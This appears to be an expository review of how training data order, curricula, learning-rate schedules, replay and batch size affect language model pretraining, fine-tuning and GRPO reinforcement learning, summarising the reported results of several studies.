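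The scores are also unreliable at the extremes. Words missing from the frequency or age tables count as zero, which pushes some code and non-English text towards the start. Some of the text placed last is not advanced, including Spanish–English verb lists in the verb-variation order and long strings of the letter A in the frequency order.

Sorting sentences by length may also change how much text a model reads per step. Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, in *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, trained models of about 65 million parameters on 10 million Italian sentences, with 256 sentences in each batch. By the tenth checkpoint, a text-generating model that started with short sentences had read 6.5 million tokens, while one that started with long sentences had read 55.9 million. The second model seemed to learn some linguistic features earlier, but this lead disappeared when the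 researchers compared the models after equal numbers of tokens. Sorting by length also cut the average training time from 6 hours 21 minutes to 4 hours 27 minutes, but only because batches of similar length need less padding.

Dini and colleagues trained models on data sorted by three difficulty scores, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and compared them with models trained on randomly ordered data, 30 for each of two designs. On part-of-speech tagging, early differences vanished after about 200 million tokens. Across all their tasks, final scores typically differed by about 0.01. In one of the few clear exceptions, a model trained on the least readable sentences first, the reverse of easy to hard, did best at recognising sentiment in tweets.

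The order had clearer effects on the models' internal representations. Models trained on text sorted by a readability score based on word and sentence length represented word length more accurately at the end of training, whether the text ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The features that benefited late in training tended to be those used for sorting, or closely related ones. A curriculum may thus improve how a model represents the property used to sort the data without improving much else.

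### Sorting by influence on the model

Human ideas of difficulty may simply be the wrong guide. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, tried a score taken from the model's own gradients. They first trained a model in random order and saved its checkpoints. For each document z in the corpus, they then computed how closely its gradient aligned with the gradients of all the other documents:

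φ(z) = average over z′ of cos( ∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′) )

Here ℓ is the loss, and the cosine is 1 if the updates that reduce the loss on each of the two documents point in the same direction. Typical documents score higher than outliers.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested this on the 10-million-word corpus of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. Earlier entrants had tried many hand-made curricula, with no consistent benefit. Schoenegger's team trained 84 models with about 100 million parameters each, using 14 data orders, three versions of the data and two model designs. The best influence-based orders raised average accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points for RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and by up to 4.6 points for Llama, which predicts the next word.

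Those gains are weaker evidence that order matters than they appear to be. The version that gained 12.4 points discarded the less influential half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, so it selected documents rather than ordering them. On the same data, a simple hand-made order that began with speech to children gained 11.8 points. The baselines were also weak, since two of the three Llama models trained in random order ended with a higher loss on held-out text than they had started with.

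Neither starting with typical documents nor starting with unusual ones was consistently better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that putting similar documents in the same batch may matter more than which kind comes first. Returning to all the data in every pass also worked better than never revisiting earlier material. The two influence-based orders that never revisited it lowered the Llama models' scores by 3 to 5 points.

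### Coming back to the easy text

A model that reads its data only once can still return to the easy end of the range, if some of the easy documents are held back. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, call this folding. With nine documents numbered from the lowest score to the highest, three folds give

1 4 7 | 2 5 8 | 3 6 9

A zigzag version reverses the middle group to 8 5 2, which avoids the sudden drop from 7 to 2. The researchers also shuffled documents within small windows to make each batch more varied.

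The first tests of these ideas used a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Under a strict sort, the model's perplexity on the lowest-scoring tenth of the data fell early and then rose during the second half of training, as the model forgot what it had learned. With three folds, perplexity did not rebound. Average accuracy was 37.1% with random order, 37.6% with a strict sort and 38.2% with two folds, but 100 folds did no better than random order. The best combination, which sorts most of the data and zigzags only around certain points, reached 38.8%.

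Picking the best of many variants on the same benchmarks exaggerates such differences. Dai and colleagues' larger runs are stronger evidence because they reused the settings chosen at the small scale. With 50 billion tokens of educational web text, the zigzag combination beat random order by 2.6 points at 160 million parameters, 2.7 at 470 million, 1.2 at 1 billion and 2.4 at 1.7 billion. These gains did not shrink steadily as the models grew, unlike those in the Pythia experiments.

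However, the score in those runs measured educational quality, not difficulty, and the learning rate fell during training, so the results also depend on how much a model learns from good data at the end. In the small-scale test, the zigzag combination raised accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 21.5% to 25.4%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a story passage, accuracy fell from 16.0% to 14.7%, and to 13.9% with a strict sort. Ending on educational text seems to make a model better at science questions but worse at understanding stories, and the average rises partly because more of the benchmarks resemble the science questions.

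## How the learning rate changes the value of late data

Dai and colleagues' best runs ended on their most educational text, while the learning rate was falling. Data order and the learning rate schedule interact, but experiments on this have so far used only text.

### A weight on every example

Adding up the update rule over a whole run gives

θ(T) = θ(0) − Σ η(t) g(t)

so each batch's gradient enters the sum multiplied by the learning rate at the moment the batch arrived. The learning rate therefore acts as a weight on each example, even if the developer never assigned one.

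If the learning rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero over T steps, the rates at each step add up to about η₀T/2. In the last tenth of training, the rate starts at η₀/10 and averages half of that, so those T/10 steps contribute η₀T/200. The last tenth of the data therefore gets 1% of the total and the first tenth gets 19%, whereas each would get 10% at a constant rate.

Developers accept this because a falling rate reduces the effect of gradient noise. Take a single weight w with loss ½w², and let the random errors in its gradient have variance σ². At a constant rate η, w never settles at zero but keeps jittering around it, with variance

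η σ² / (2 − η)

The remaining loss is 0.053σ² for η = 0.1 and 0.005σ² for η = 0.01, so cutting the learning rate tenfold removes about 90% of it. The cut also makes real progress ten times slower, but this is worthwhile at the end of a run on shuffled data, when the model has little left to gain from any one batch.

Two schedules are common. The cosine schedule falls throughout training:

η(t) = η₀ [ (1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 · cos(πt/T) ]

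where α is the final rate as a fraction of the peak. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) rises briefly to the peak, stays there for most of the run and falls only near the end. One popular version of that fall is η₀(1 − √r) + η_T √r, where r runs from 0 to 1 during the decay and η_T is the final rate. Leaving out the warm-up, the last tenth of the data gets these shares:

| Schedule | Share of the summed learning rate |
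|---|---|
| constant | 10% |
| WSD, falling over the last 20% to a third of the peak | 4.7% |
| WSD, falling over the last 20% to zero | 1.6% |
| linear to zero | 1.0% |
| cosine to zero | 0.2% |

The choice of learning rate schedule matters little for shuffled data, because the last part of the data resembles the rest and giving it less weight has almost no effect. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and reached almost the same final loss with cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules.

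### Saving the best data for last

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the last tenth of the training data is better than the rest. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. A classifier scored each document by its resemblance to good sources, such as popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The researchers then ordered the documents from lowest to highest quality, from highest to lowest, or randomly.

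At a constant rate of 0.003, ascending order gave a much lower validation loss than shuffling. Most of that advantage disappeared with a WSD schedule ending at 0.00001, and with a cosine schedule the sorted run did worse than the shuffled one. Luo and colleagues then separately varied the length of the decay, from 0% to 37% of training, and the final rate. Sorting helped less as the decay got longer and as the final rate got lower. These trends are stronger evidence that decay reduces the benefit of sorting than the comparison of three schedules, which differ in several ways at once.

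The validation set consisted of the 100,000 highest-scoring documents from a held-out part of the corpus. It therefore resembles the end of the sorted run, and a model that has just read such text at a high rate has an advantage on it. The average scores on eight benchmarks are less tidy:

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Ascending quality |
|---|---|---|
| cosine | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| WSD | 50.6 | 50.3 |
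| constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.9 | 51.0 |

Under a cosine schedule, the sorted run scored 0.6 points higher than the shuffled run, even though its validation loss was higher. A gap this small could be noise, so these scores alone are weak evidence.

Luo and colleagues also tried folding, the method from Dai and colleagues that passes through the quality range several times. With three folds and a cosine schedule, it did better than a strict sort but worse than shuffling. At a constant learning rate, the strict sort did best. Folding may therefore have helped in earlier work partly because it placed some of the good text before the learning rate fell.

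The simplest remedy is to stop the learning rate decay early. The best final rate was close to zero for shuffled data but around 0.001, a third of the peak, for sorted data. At that rate, the sorted runs beat the best shuffled ones.

### Averaging checkpoints

The other remedy keeps the rate constant and averages the parameters of the last few checkpoints, so that their random errors partly cancel. Suppose the updates g₁, g₂ and g₃ lead from a model M₀ to three successive checkpoints. Their plain average is

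M₀ + g₁ + ⅔ g₂ + ⅓ g₃

which gives the updates the same weights as a falling learning rate would. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM*, turned this into a general correspondence, in which suitable averaging weights imitate a cosine, linear or inverse-square-root decay. The two methods still differ, because the model computes g₂ and g₃ while it is moving at full speed. The length of the averaging window mattered more in their experiments than the number of checkpoints or the gap between them. With high-quality data at the end, averaging beat WSD by 3.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

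Averaging checkpoints with weights that mimic a steep learning rate decay again gives late data little influence. In one such scheme that Luo and colleagues tried, the earliest of six checkpoints got 42% of the weight and the last got 5%. On sorted data, this scheme scored slightly below a plain average. On shuffled data, averaging in place of decay scored 0.6 points below WSD.

The gains were larger in a simulation of mid-training, which used 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text followed by 5 billion of better text. Averaging plus sorting within both phases raised the mean score from 47.5 to 48.7. Sorting only the better text gave no gain, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes only from training on the best documents last. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting also moves the worst documents to the start, so the model has time to forget them.

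The main reported gain, 1.64% in average score over shuffled data with standard decay, comes from combining sorted data, a moderate decay and averaging. It is the best result from a sweep of final learning rates, selected on the same benchmarks used to report it, so the gain would probably be smaller on a fresh test.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test, but changed the data mixture instead of sorting the data. They trained with cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra books, papers and encyclopaedias in the last 10% of training. WSD with the extra curated text had the best average score, 38.1. Cosine with the same text scored slightly below cosine without it. If both schedules end at a tenth of the peak learning rate and the WSD decay is linear, the last tenth of training gets about 2% of the summed learning rate under cosine and 6% under WSD. This difference explains why the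 curated text helped less under cosine, but not why it lowered the score. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs time to adapt to a new mixture, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for that.

Late data can still have a large effect while the learning rate decays. In another test, Li and colleagues ran two 50,000-step decays from the same checkpoint, one with 7% instruction data added. The addition raised the score on MMLU from 43.8 to 51.2 and lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 63.2 to 57.8.

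### The best data schedule can reverse

The most systematic study so far is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 training runs. Its main model has 630 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical text. They kept the number of maths tokens fixed within each comparison and never repeated any.

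A fixed budget means that diluting the maths requires starting it earlier. If maths makes up a fraction α of all the tokens in this second phase, and a fraction γ of each batch once it enters, it has to enter at

t = T (1 − α/γ)

With α = 10%, maths appears only in the last tenth of the phase if the batches containing it are pure maths, or throughout the last half if they are 20% maths. Mixing web text into the final stage is a form of replay, which means including earlier kinds of data in a later phase.

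The table gives the lowest loss on held-out maths text, with the best share of maths per batch in brackets:

| Learning rate in the second phase | 10% maths | 25% maths | 48% maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls throughout | 1.611 (20%) | 1.502 (40%) | 1.419 (70%) |
| constant | 1.542 (100%) | 1.472 (100%) | 1.422 (100%) |
| falls from the moment maths enters | 1.539 (100%) | 1.448 (100%) | 1.383 (100%) |
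| falls over the last 40% of the maths stage | 1.516 (100%) | 1.428 (100%) | 1.369 (100%) |

When the learning rate fell throughout training, replay helped. With 10% maths data, saving all of it for the end gave a loss of 1.679, compared with 1.611 for the mixture. When the learning rate was constant, training on pure maths at the end was best for every budget, so changing only the learning rate reversed the ranking.

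The learning rate applied to the maths data explains much of this. When the rate falls throughout training, maths confined to the last tenth is learned at an average of 7% of the peak rate. If the same tokens are spread over the last half, the average is just over a quarter of the peak. With a constant rate, spreading them out doesn't raise the average, and it gives the model more time to forget the maths it saw first.

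The researchers then kept the data fixed and varied when the learning-rate decay started. In all 19 sweeps, the best decay covered only the last 10–40% of the maths stage. The best length was 40% for the main model with an abrupt switch to maths, and 20% for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. In the main tests of that larger model, starting the decay as soon as maths entered was worse than not decaying at all.

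These results concern validation loss on one target domain, mostly maths, with a check on code. A lower loss on maths usually came with a higher loss on web text, except when the learning rate fell throughout. A developer who wants a good general model might therefore accept a worse maths result.

### A quadratic model of the reversal

The paper also derives the reversal from a simplified model with a quadratic loss. The model divides the directions in parameter space into three groups: those that both web and maths text train, those that only web text trains, and those that only maths text trains. Timing matters only for the maths-only directions, because both kinds of text train the shared directions equally well.

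Let γ(t) be the share of maths at time t, and define

R(s) = ∫ η(t) γ(t) dt, from s to the end of training

which is the total learning rate that maths has yet to receive after time s. A maths-only direction with curvature λ, initial error θ₀ and noise variance ν then contributes the following to the expected final loss:

½ λ θ₀² e^(−2λR(0)) + ½ h λ ν ∫ η(s)² e^(−2λR(s)) ds

where h is the time between updates. The first term is what the model has not yet learned. The second is noise that entered at time s and that later training on maths has not corrected.

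When the learning rate is constant, R(0) equals the rate times the maths budget, so the timing of the maths affects only the noise term. Putting all the maths last makes R(s) as large as possible at every moment and removes the most noise. When the rate falls during training, moving maths earlier means the model trains on it at a higher rate. This increases R(0), so the model learns more, but it leaves less maths to correct noise that enters later. The paper proves that saving all the maths for the end stops being optimal if a linear decay removes more than about 37% of the peak rate and the maths budget is small enough. Under stronger assumptions, the best schedule starts with pure web text, moves through a mixture with a rising share of maths, and ends with pure maths.

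A second theorem, which also relies on assumptions about the curvature of the loss, shows that for a small maths budget and a long run, the best decay begins strictly after the switch to maths. Updates at a high learning rate first correct the noise from the long web phase, and the decay then reduces the noise those updates add.

In this model, web text has an average gradient of zero in the maths-only directions, so only its random noise can damage what was learned from maths. In real training, forgetting is probably more direct. The model also assumes plain SGD, while the experiments used AdamW.

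### What the final model retains

The summed learning rate is an incomplete measure of influence. Under linear decay to zero, it gives the first tenth of the data 19 times as much weight as the last, yet that would be a poor reason to put the best data first, since later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured both effects together. They took a finished model and computed its loss on every training batch B(t), in the original order:

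re-evaluation loss at t = L( B(t); θ(T) )

A plot of the final model's loss on each training batch, ordered by when the model saw it, has a valley, usually somewhat before the end of training. The curve would be flat if the model retained all its data equally. Loss on early batches is almost as high as on text the model has never seen, and the last batches arrived when the learning rate was too low for them to change the model much.

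They tested whether the valley is a good place for valuable data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models of 610 million parameters, each on 50 billion tokens, and put 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. Under all three schedules, loss on code-rich text was lowest when that text was placed in the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. One schedule cut the rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. Placing the code before this cut worked better than placing it after, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after the cut.

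Measuring the curve requires a finished run, so Bergsma and colleagues looked for a way to predict it. AdamW shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, by a factor that depends on the weight decay λ (here a setting of the optimiser, not a curvature):

θ(t) = (1 − η(t)λ) θ(t−1) − η(t) u(t)

where u(t) is the processed gradient. The weight of step i in the final model is therefore proportional to

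c(i) = η(i) × Π (1 − η(j)λ)

with the product running over all later steps j. With η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.1, each step removes one part in 20,000, so an update keeps about 37% of its weight after 20,000 steps. The averaging timescale expresses this as a fraction of the run:

τ = 1/(ηλT)

For a run of 100,000 steps, τ is 0.2.

With linear decay from a peak η, the weight c is greatest when a fraction √τ of the run remains, if the warm-up is ignored. For τ = 0.2 that is 55% of the way through, and for τ = 0.01 it is 90%. This is still too early, because an update computed for a very different model loses relevance as training continues. Bergsma and colleagues therefore modelled the curve's shape as

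1 − √c · x^m

where c is rescaled, x is the fraction of training completed, and m is an exponent fitted to small models. If m were 1, the predicted valley for τ = 0.2 would move from 55% to 75% of the run. Values of m fitted on models of 111 million parameters predicted the shapes of curves for models of up to 3.3 billion, with a correlation of about 0.98.

The method also explains why Meta found that adding maths training problems at the end of pretraining helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-parameter version. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. With batches of 16 million tokens, that is about three steps with a learning rate near zero, so those problems could hardly have changed the model.

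In their own larger test, they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model for 18 billion tokens and inserted 1.3 billion tokens of maths-rich text either halfway through or at the end. Inserting it halfway through worked better at all three learning rates they tried, though the differences were small. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse on maths text than before the extra training, even with the better placement.

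A low re-evaluation loss means that the model retains particular batches, not necessarily that it has learned something general from them. Bergsma and colleagues found that the re-evaluation loss curve ranks positions within one run well but is much less useful for choosing between runs with different optimiser settings. Their advice to place good data before the end also fits the October study's preference for ending on pure maths. Bergsma and colleagues kept the schedule fixed and moved the data away from the steps with a tiny learning rate, while the October study kept the data in place and shortened the decay.

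### Smaller batches for cleaner data

Larger batches also limit noise, much as a lower learning rate does. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived a scaling law that includes data quality, which they define as the variance σ² of random errors in the training targets. For a constant learning rate, the remaining loss after time T is roughly proportional to

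T^(−s) + η ∫ K(T − t) σ²(t)/b(t) dt

where b(t) is the batch size, s measures how easy the task is, and K is a function that shrinks as noise recedes into the past. The first term falls as the model takes more steps. The second adds up noise, with recent noise counting most. If the batch size is constant, the clean data should therefore come last.

The law also suggests changing the batch size when training reaches the clean data. If noise is the main obstacle and the new data have a quarter of the error variance, batches can be a quarter of the size. This keeps the noise per step the same and gives the model four times as many steps on those tokens. If the main obstacle is too few steps, batches should stay as small as the hardware allows until a final increase in batch size.

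Zhu and colleagues used this result to derive a mid-training recipe that cuts the batch size at the switch to better data, holds it low and then raises it. They tested it over 108 billion tokens on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. The model averaged 51.5 on 14 benchmarks with the recipe, 49.8 with WSD and 48.5 with cosine. On public maths and code data, a dense model with 600 million parameters averaged 18.5 with the recipe and 15.2 with the best alternative.

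Extra steps alone do not explain the gain. In a separate test, the run with a constant small batch took the most steps but scored 46.9, while the run that cut the batch size and then raised it scored 49.1. On ordinary pretraining text, where quality does not change, cutting the batch size was slightly worse than only raising it. The recipe took 10–20% longer for the same number of tokens because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

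The theory assumes that good data is a cleaner version of bad data and teaches the same things. This assumption fits a well-edited encyclopaedia article better than a corpus of mathematics, which also teaches things that web text does not. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of quality cannot capture this difference in content.

### When replay helps the new task

Developers normally replay earlier training data to stop a model from forgetting its earlier abilities, and they assume that this slows learning of the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help the new task too. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million distinct tokens of maths, code or instructions. In fine-tuning, replaying web text lowered the loss on the new domain as much as using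 up to 1.87 times as much new data would have. In a mid-training setup with a single learning-rate schedule, the equivalent was up to 2.06 times as much.

The mid-training result is consistent with the October study, in which replay helped only when the rate fell throughout the second phase. Kotha and Liang used a WSD schedule that decayed over just the last 10% of training, but the new data, even repeated 32 times, filled only 3%, so the decay began long before the new data arrived. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the new data get an average of 16% of the peak rate without replay. If three-quarters of the final stage is replay, the same data are spread over the last 12.5% of training and get an average of 60%. By the October study's standard, this decay starts too early, and replay partly makes up for it.

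The learning rate schedule also mattered far more than replay in these experiments. For maths, decaying the learning rate over the last 10% of training instead of the whole run had about the same effect as using 28 times more data.

This explanation does not cover fine-tuning, where the second stage had its own cosine schedule. Adding replay lengthened both the stage and its schedule, so the new data got about the same average learning rate with or without replay. Replay more likely helped because the new data was scarce. A model that sees 4 million tokens over and over can overfit them, and replay may limit this. Kotha and Liang reproduced the effect in a linear regression with few, noisy examples. They also saw the loss spike at the start of fine-tuning, which replay may reduce. The October study had billions of maths tokens and used each at most once, so its models had little chance to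 overfit. When Kotha and Liang moved three-quarters of the new data into pretraining, replay stopped helping and sometimes hurt.

Replay also helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, raising accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and 2% on questions in Basque. Both are probably rare in that model's pretraining data. In those runs replay added training steps instead of replacing others, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The studies suggest that replay benefits the new task when its data are scarce enough to need repeating, or when the learning rate has already fallen by the time the model trains on them. When fresh data are plentiful and the rate is high, replay mainly protects earlier abilities, which is also why developers replay text when they add images to a language model.

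## Problem order in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Difficulty matters more directly in reinforcement learning than it does for pretraining text sorted by readability or word frequency. A problem that is far too easy or far too hard may teach the model nothing, whereas even an easy pretraining document gives some gradient because the model's predictions are never perfect.

### Eight answers to one problem

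Most reinforcement learning studies of problem order use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward R, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

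For a model that solves a problem with probability p, all eight answers agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.1% to 50% and then to 99%. The problem almost never produces a gradient at 0.1%, nearly always does at 50%, and rarely does at 99%. A set of problems that suits the model at the start therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, while problems that were too hard at first become the most useful.

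Groups with mixed results also differ in how much they teach. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when k of G answers are right, the update equals

√(k(G − k)) / G

times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the right and wrong answers. The factor is 0.5 for four right answers out of eight and 0.33 for one or seven. Larger groups help with extreme problems, but they are expensive. By the same paper's formula, coming within 10% of the gradient from a very large group takes about 5 answers at a 50% success rate, 14 at 90% and 126 at 99%.

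A group with zero advantage can still change the model. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one training started from, and this penalty remains when the reward signal vanishes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When training used only these problems, the penalty dominated the updates.

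### Dropping problems that teach nothing

The simplest response is to filter the problems. Before training, the POLARIS recipe removes problems that the model solves in all eight attempts. After each stage, it also removes those with a success rate above 90%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers to more problems than it needs, discards any group of answers that all receive the same reward, and refills the batch. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes both, along with a method that keeps only problems with a success rate near one half. All of these methods produce a curriculum without sorting the problems, because easy problems drop out as the model masters them.

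Filtering after generation wastes computation. At a 90% success rate, DAPO must generate about 1.8 groups of eight answers per usable group. At 99%, it needs about 13. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead predicts each problem's success rate before the model answers it, and generates answers only to problems of intermediate difficulty. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* sorts problems into bins and keeps one estimate per bin, so each attempted problem updates the estimate for its whole bin.

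Permanently deleting hard problems is riskier. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 901 problems, which earlier work had labeled "easy", "learnable" or "unlearnable", through five GRPO runs of 120 steps. Groups of eight responses had zero advantage 21% of the time for easy problems, 53% for learnable ones and 68% for unlearnable ones. Yet all 156 unlearnable problems produced a gradient at least once. About a fifth of them did so as often as the average learnable problem, but the model still improved on them only slowly. Learning from the reward requires a nonzero advantage, but having one doesn't guarantee much progress.

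### Easy-to-hard against random order

Controlled tests on text-only models give little support for starting with easy problems, although the arithmetic of zero-advantage groups seems to favour it. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, then tested them on harder levels than those used in training. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, all with the same number of updates.

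Mordig and colleagues found no schedule that was consistently better than random order, in either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. On word problems with at least 11 reasoning steps, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% before training, 27% after GRPO with problems in random order and 28% with problems ordered from easy to hard. Some single difficulty levels showed larger gaps, but some of these favored random order and others favored a curriculum. The study compared only final accuracy, so a curriculum might still have made learning faster.

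Another of their results suggests why random order does so well. On a second kind of word problem, the same Llama model started at 4% on the hardest training level. At that rate, 72% of groups of eight answers would contain no right one. The model still reached 94% with either order. Easier problems in the same mixture probably raised its success rate on the hard ones until those became useful for training, without any scheduling.

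A strict curriculum can also make results worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a text-only model with 107 million parameters on short stories about people and objects. They varied the number of reasoning steps and distracting events, then used GRPO on a fixed total of 220,000 tasks. Mixing all levels evenly worked better overall than training in three blocks from easy to hard, and three blocks worked better than six, although the blocks helped on the hardest cases. The researchers suggest that each new block overwrites some of what the model learned from earlier ones, and that the model uses part of its training to adapt. Pretraining curricula that never return to easy text have the same weakness.

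### When training on hard problems also helps with easy ones

A curriculum does not need to return to easy problems if training on hard ones keeps improving the model on them. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, turned this into a measurement. Let g_i and g_j be the gradients for difficulty levels i and j. A small step on level j changes the loss on level i by about −η g_i·g_j, where η is the learning rate. A step on level i itself changes it by −η g_i·g_i. Their "relative transfer" is the ratio

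Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

A value of 1 means training on level j helps level i as much as training on i directly, and a negative value means training on j harms i. The measure is not symmetric. If g_i = (2, 0) and g_j = (1, 1), then Re(i, j) is 0.5 but Re(j, i) is 1.

Ding and Ye applied this to supervised fine-tuning of a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used Sudoku grids graded by the number of blank cells, artificial maths problems (iGSM) graded by the number of steps, and programming tasks (KodCode) graded by how often a GPT model solved them. A "mixed" schedule followed the curriculum but replaced half of each stage with random problems.

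| Schedule | Sudoku | iGSM | KodCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| mixed | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| adaptive | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

On Sudoku, training on the hardest grids kept lowering the loss on easier ones, so the model could move on without forgetting. Transfer back to easier levels was much weaker on the other two tasks, where schedules with more variety did better. Every 25 steps, the adaptive schedule uses eight examples per level to estimate relative transfer. When transfer from the current level is weak, it adds more problems from the levels that benefit least.

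This explanation of why curricula work on some tasks and not others is sensible, but it rests on only three tasks, and the smaller differences could be noise. The iGSM and KodCode tests had 200 questions each, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The KodCode result also depends on the threshold for adding harder problems. With a different threshold, the adaptive schedule scored 59.8%, below random order. Results from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model are stronger evidence, since the adaptive schedule scored 87.5% on iGSM, compared with 67.3% for the best fixed schedule.

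Ding and Ye tested fine-tuning on worked solutions and on the model's own answers, but not GRPO. In GRPO, the measure would fail when every group at level i has zero advantage, because g_i then contains no reward signal and the ratio is meaningless. These cases matter most, since training on another level might be what the model needs before it can solve level i.

### The definition of difficulty decides the winner

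A problem can be hard because it is long, confusingly worded or unfamiliar to the model, and sorting by each of these gives a different order. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects by fine-tuning the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 20,000 text-only mathematics problems with solutions. They measured the difficulty of the problem itself, the model's surprisal, confidence and uncertainty, and how much its success varied between attempts. For each measure, they compared ascending, descending and random order.

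Neither direction was consistently better. When problems were sorted by the number of reasoning steps, training Llama on the longest solutions first gave 70.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 60.4% for shortest first and 62.5% for random order. On the harder MATH problems, Gemma did best with the shortest first, scoring 25.8%, compared with 19.5% for longest first and 21.7% for random order.

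These scores come from samples of 512 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. The main tables contain 300 comparisons with random order, so some large gaps would appear by chance. In a second set of runs, Jia and colleagues split the problems into three tiers and shuffled within each tier. Llama's score with the longest solutions first barely changed, at 69.9%. The score for sorting from low to high token-level uncertainty, which had also looked successful, fell from 70.1% to 63.5%. The effect of solution length on Llama is therefore more believable than many of the others.

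One of their measures is p(1 − p), the variance of right and wrong answers, which is also highest for the most useful problems in GRPO. Starting with high-variance problems beat starting with low-variance ones in 12 of 15 comparisons. Zero advantage cannot explain this, because in supervised fine-tuning every worked solution gives a gradient. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which followed a cosine schedule, so apart from a short warm-up, problems near the start of each pass got larger updates than those near the end.

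### Shrinking the reasoning budget

A curriculum can also keep the problems the same and change how much the model may write. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) trained the text-only Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. Part of the reward rose as an answer's length approached a target of L tokens, then fell to zero at 2L. The curriculum lowered L from 256 to 87 in three steps over 600 updates, while the comparison run used 87 throughout.

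| Trained and tested on GSM8K | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 83.6% | 258 |
| fixed budget of 87 | 82.7% | 87 |
| budget falling from 256 to 87 | 86.2% | 89 |

On SVAMP, a set of altered word problems, the model scored 85.0% with the same curriculum and 77.7% with the fixed budget. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 38.8% to 43.4%, but this is weaker evidence because the paper uses MATH500 for both training and testing.

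The length reward may also have a zero-advantage problem. With a target of 87 tokens, answers of 200 and 258 tokens both earn no length reward, so a group of long answers provides no training signal toward shorter ones. With a target of 256, the two answers earn different length rewards. Gradually lowering the target can therefore keep the length reward informative as answers get shorter.

The pace of the change also matters. When the target dropped once, from 256 to 87 tokens halfway through training, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 52.4%, and answers still averaged 248 tokens. Three smaller drops and seven smaller drops both gave 57.9% accuracy, with answers averaging 135 and 115 tokens respectively. Lowering the target by equal amounts instead of equal proportions raised accuracy to 60.0%, with answers averaging 140 tokens.

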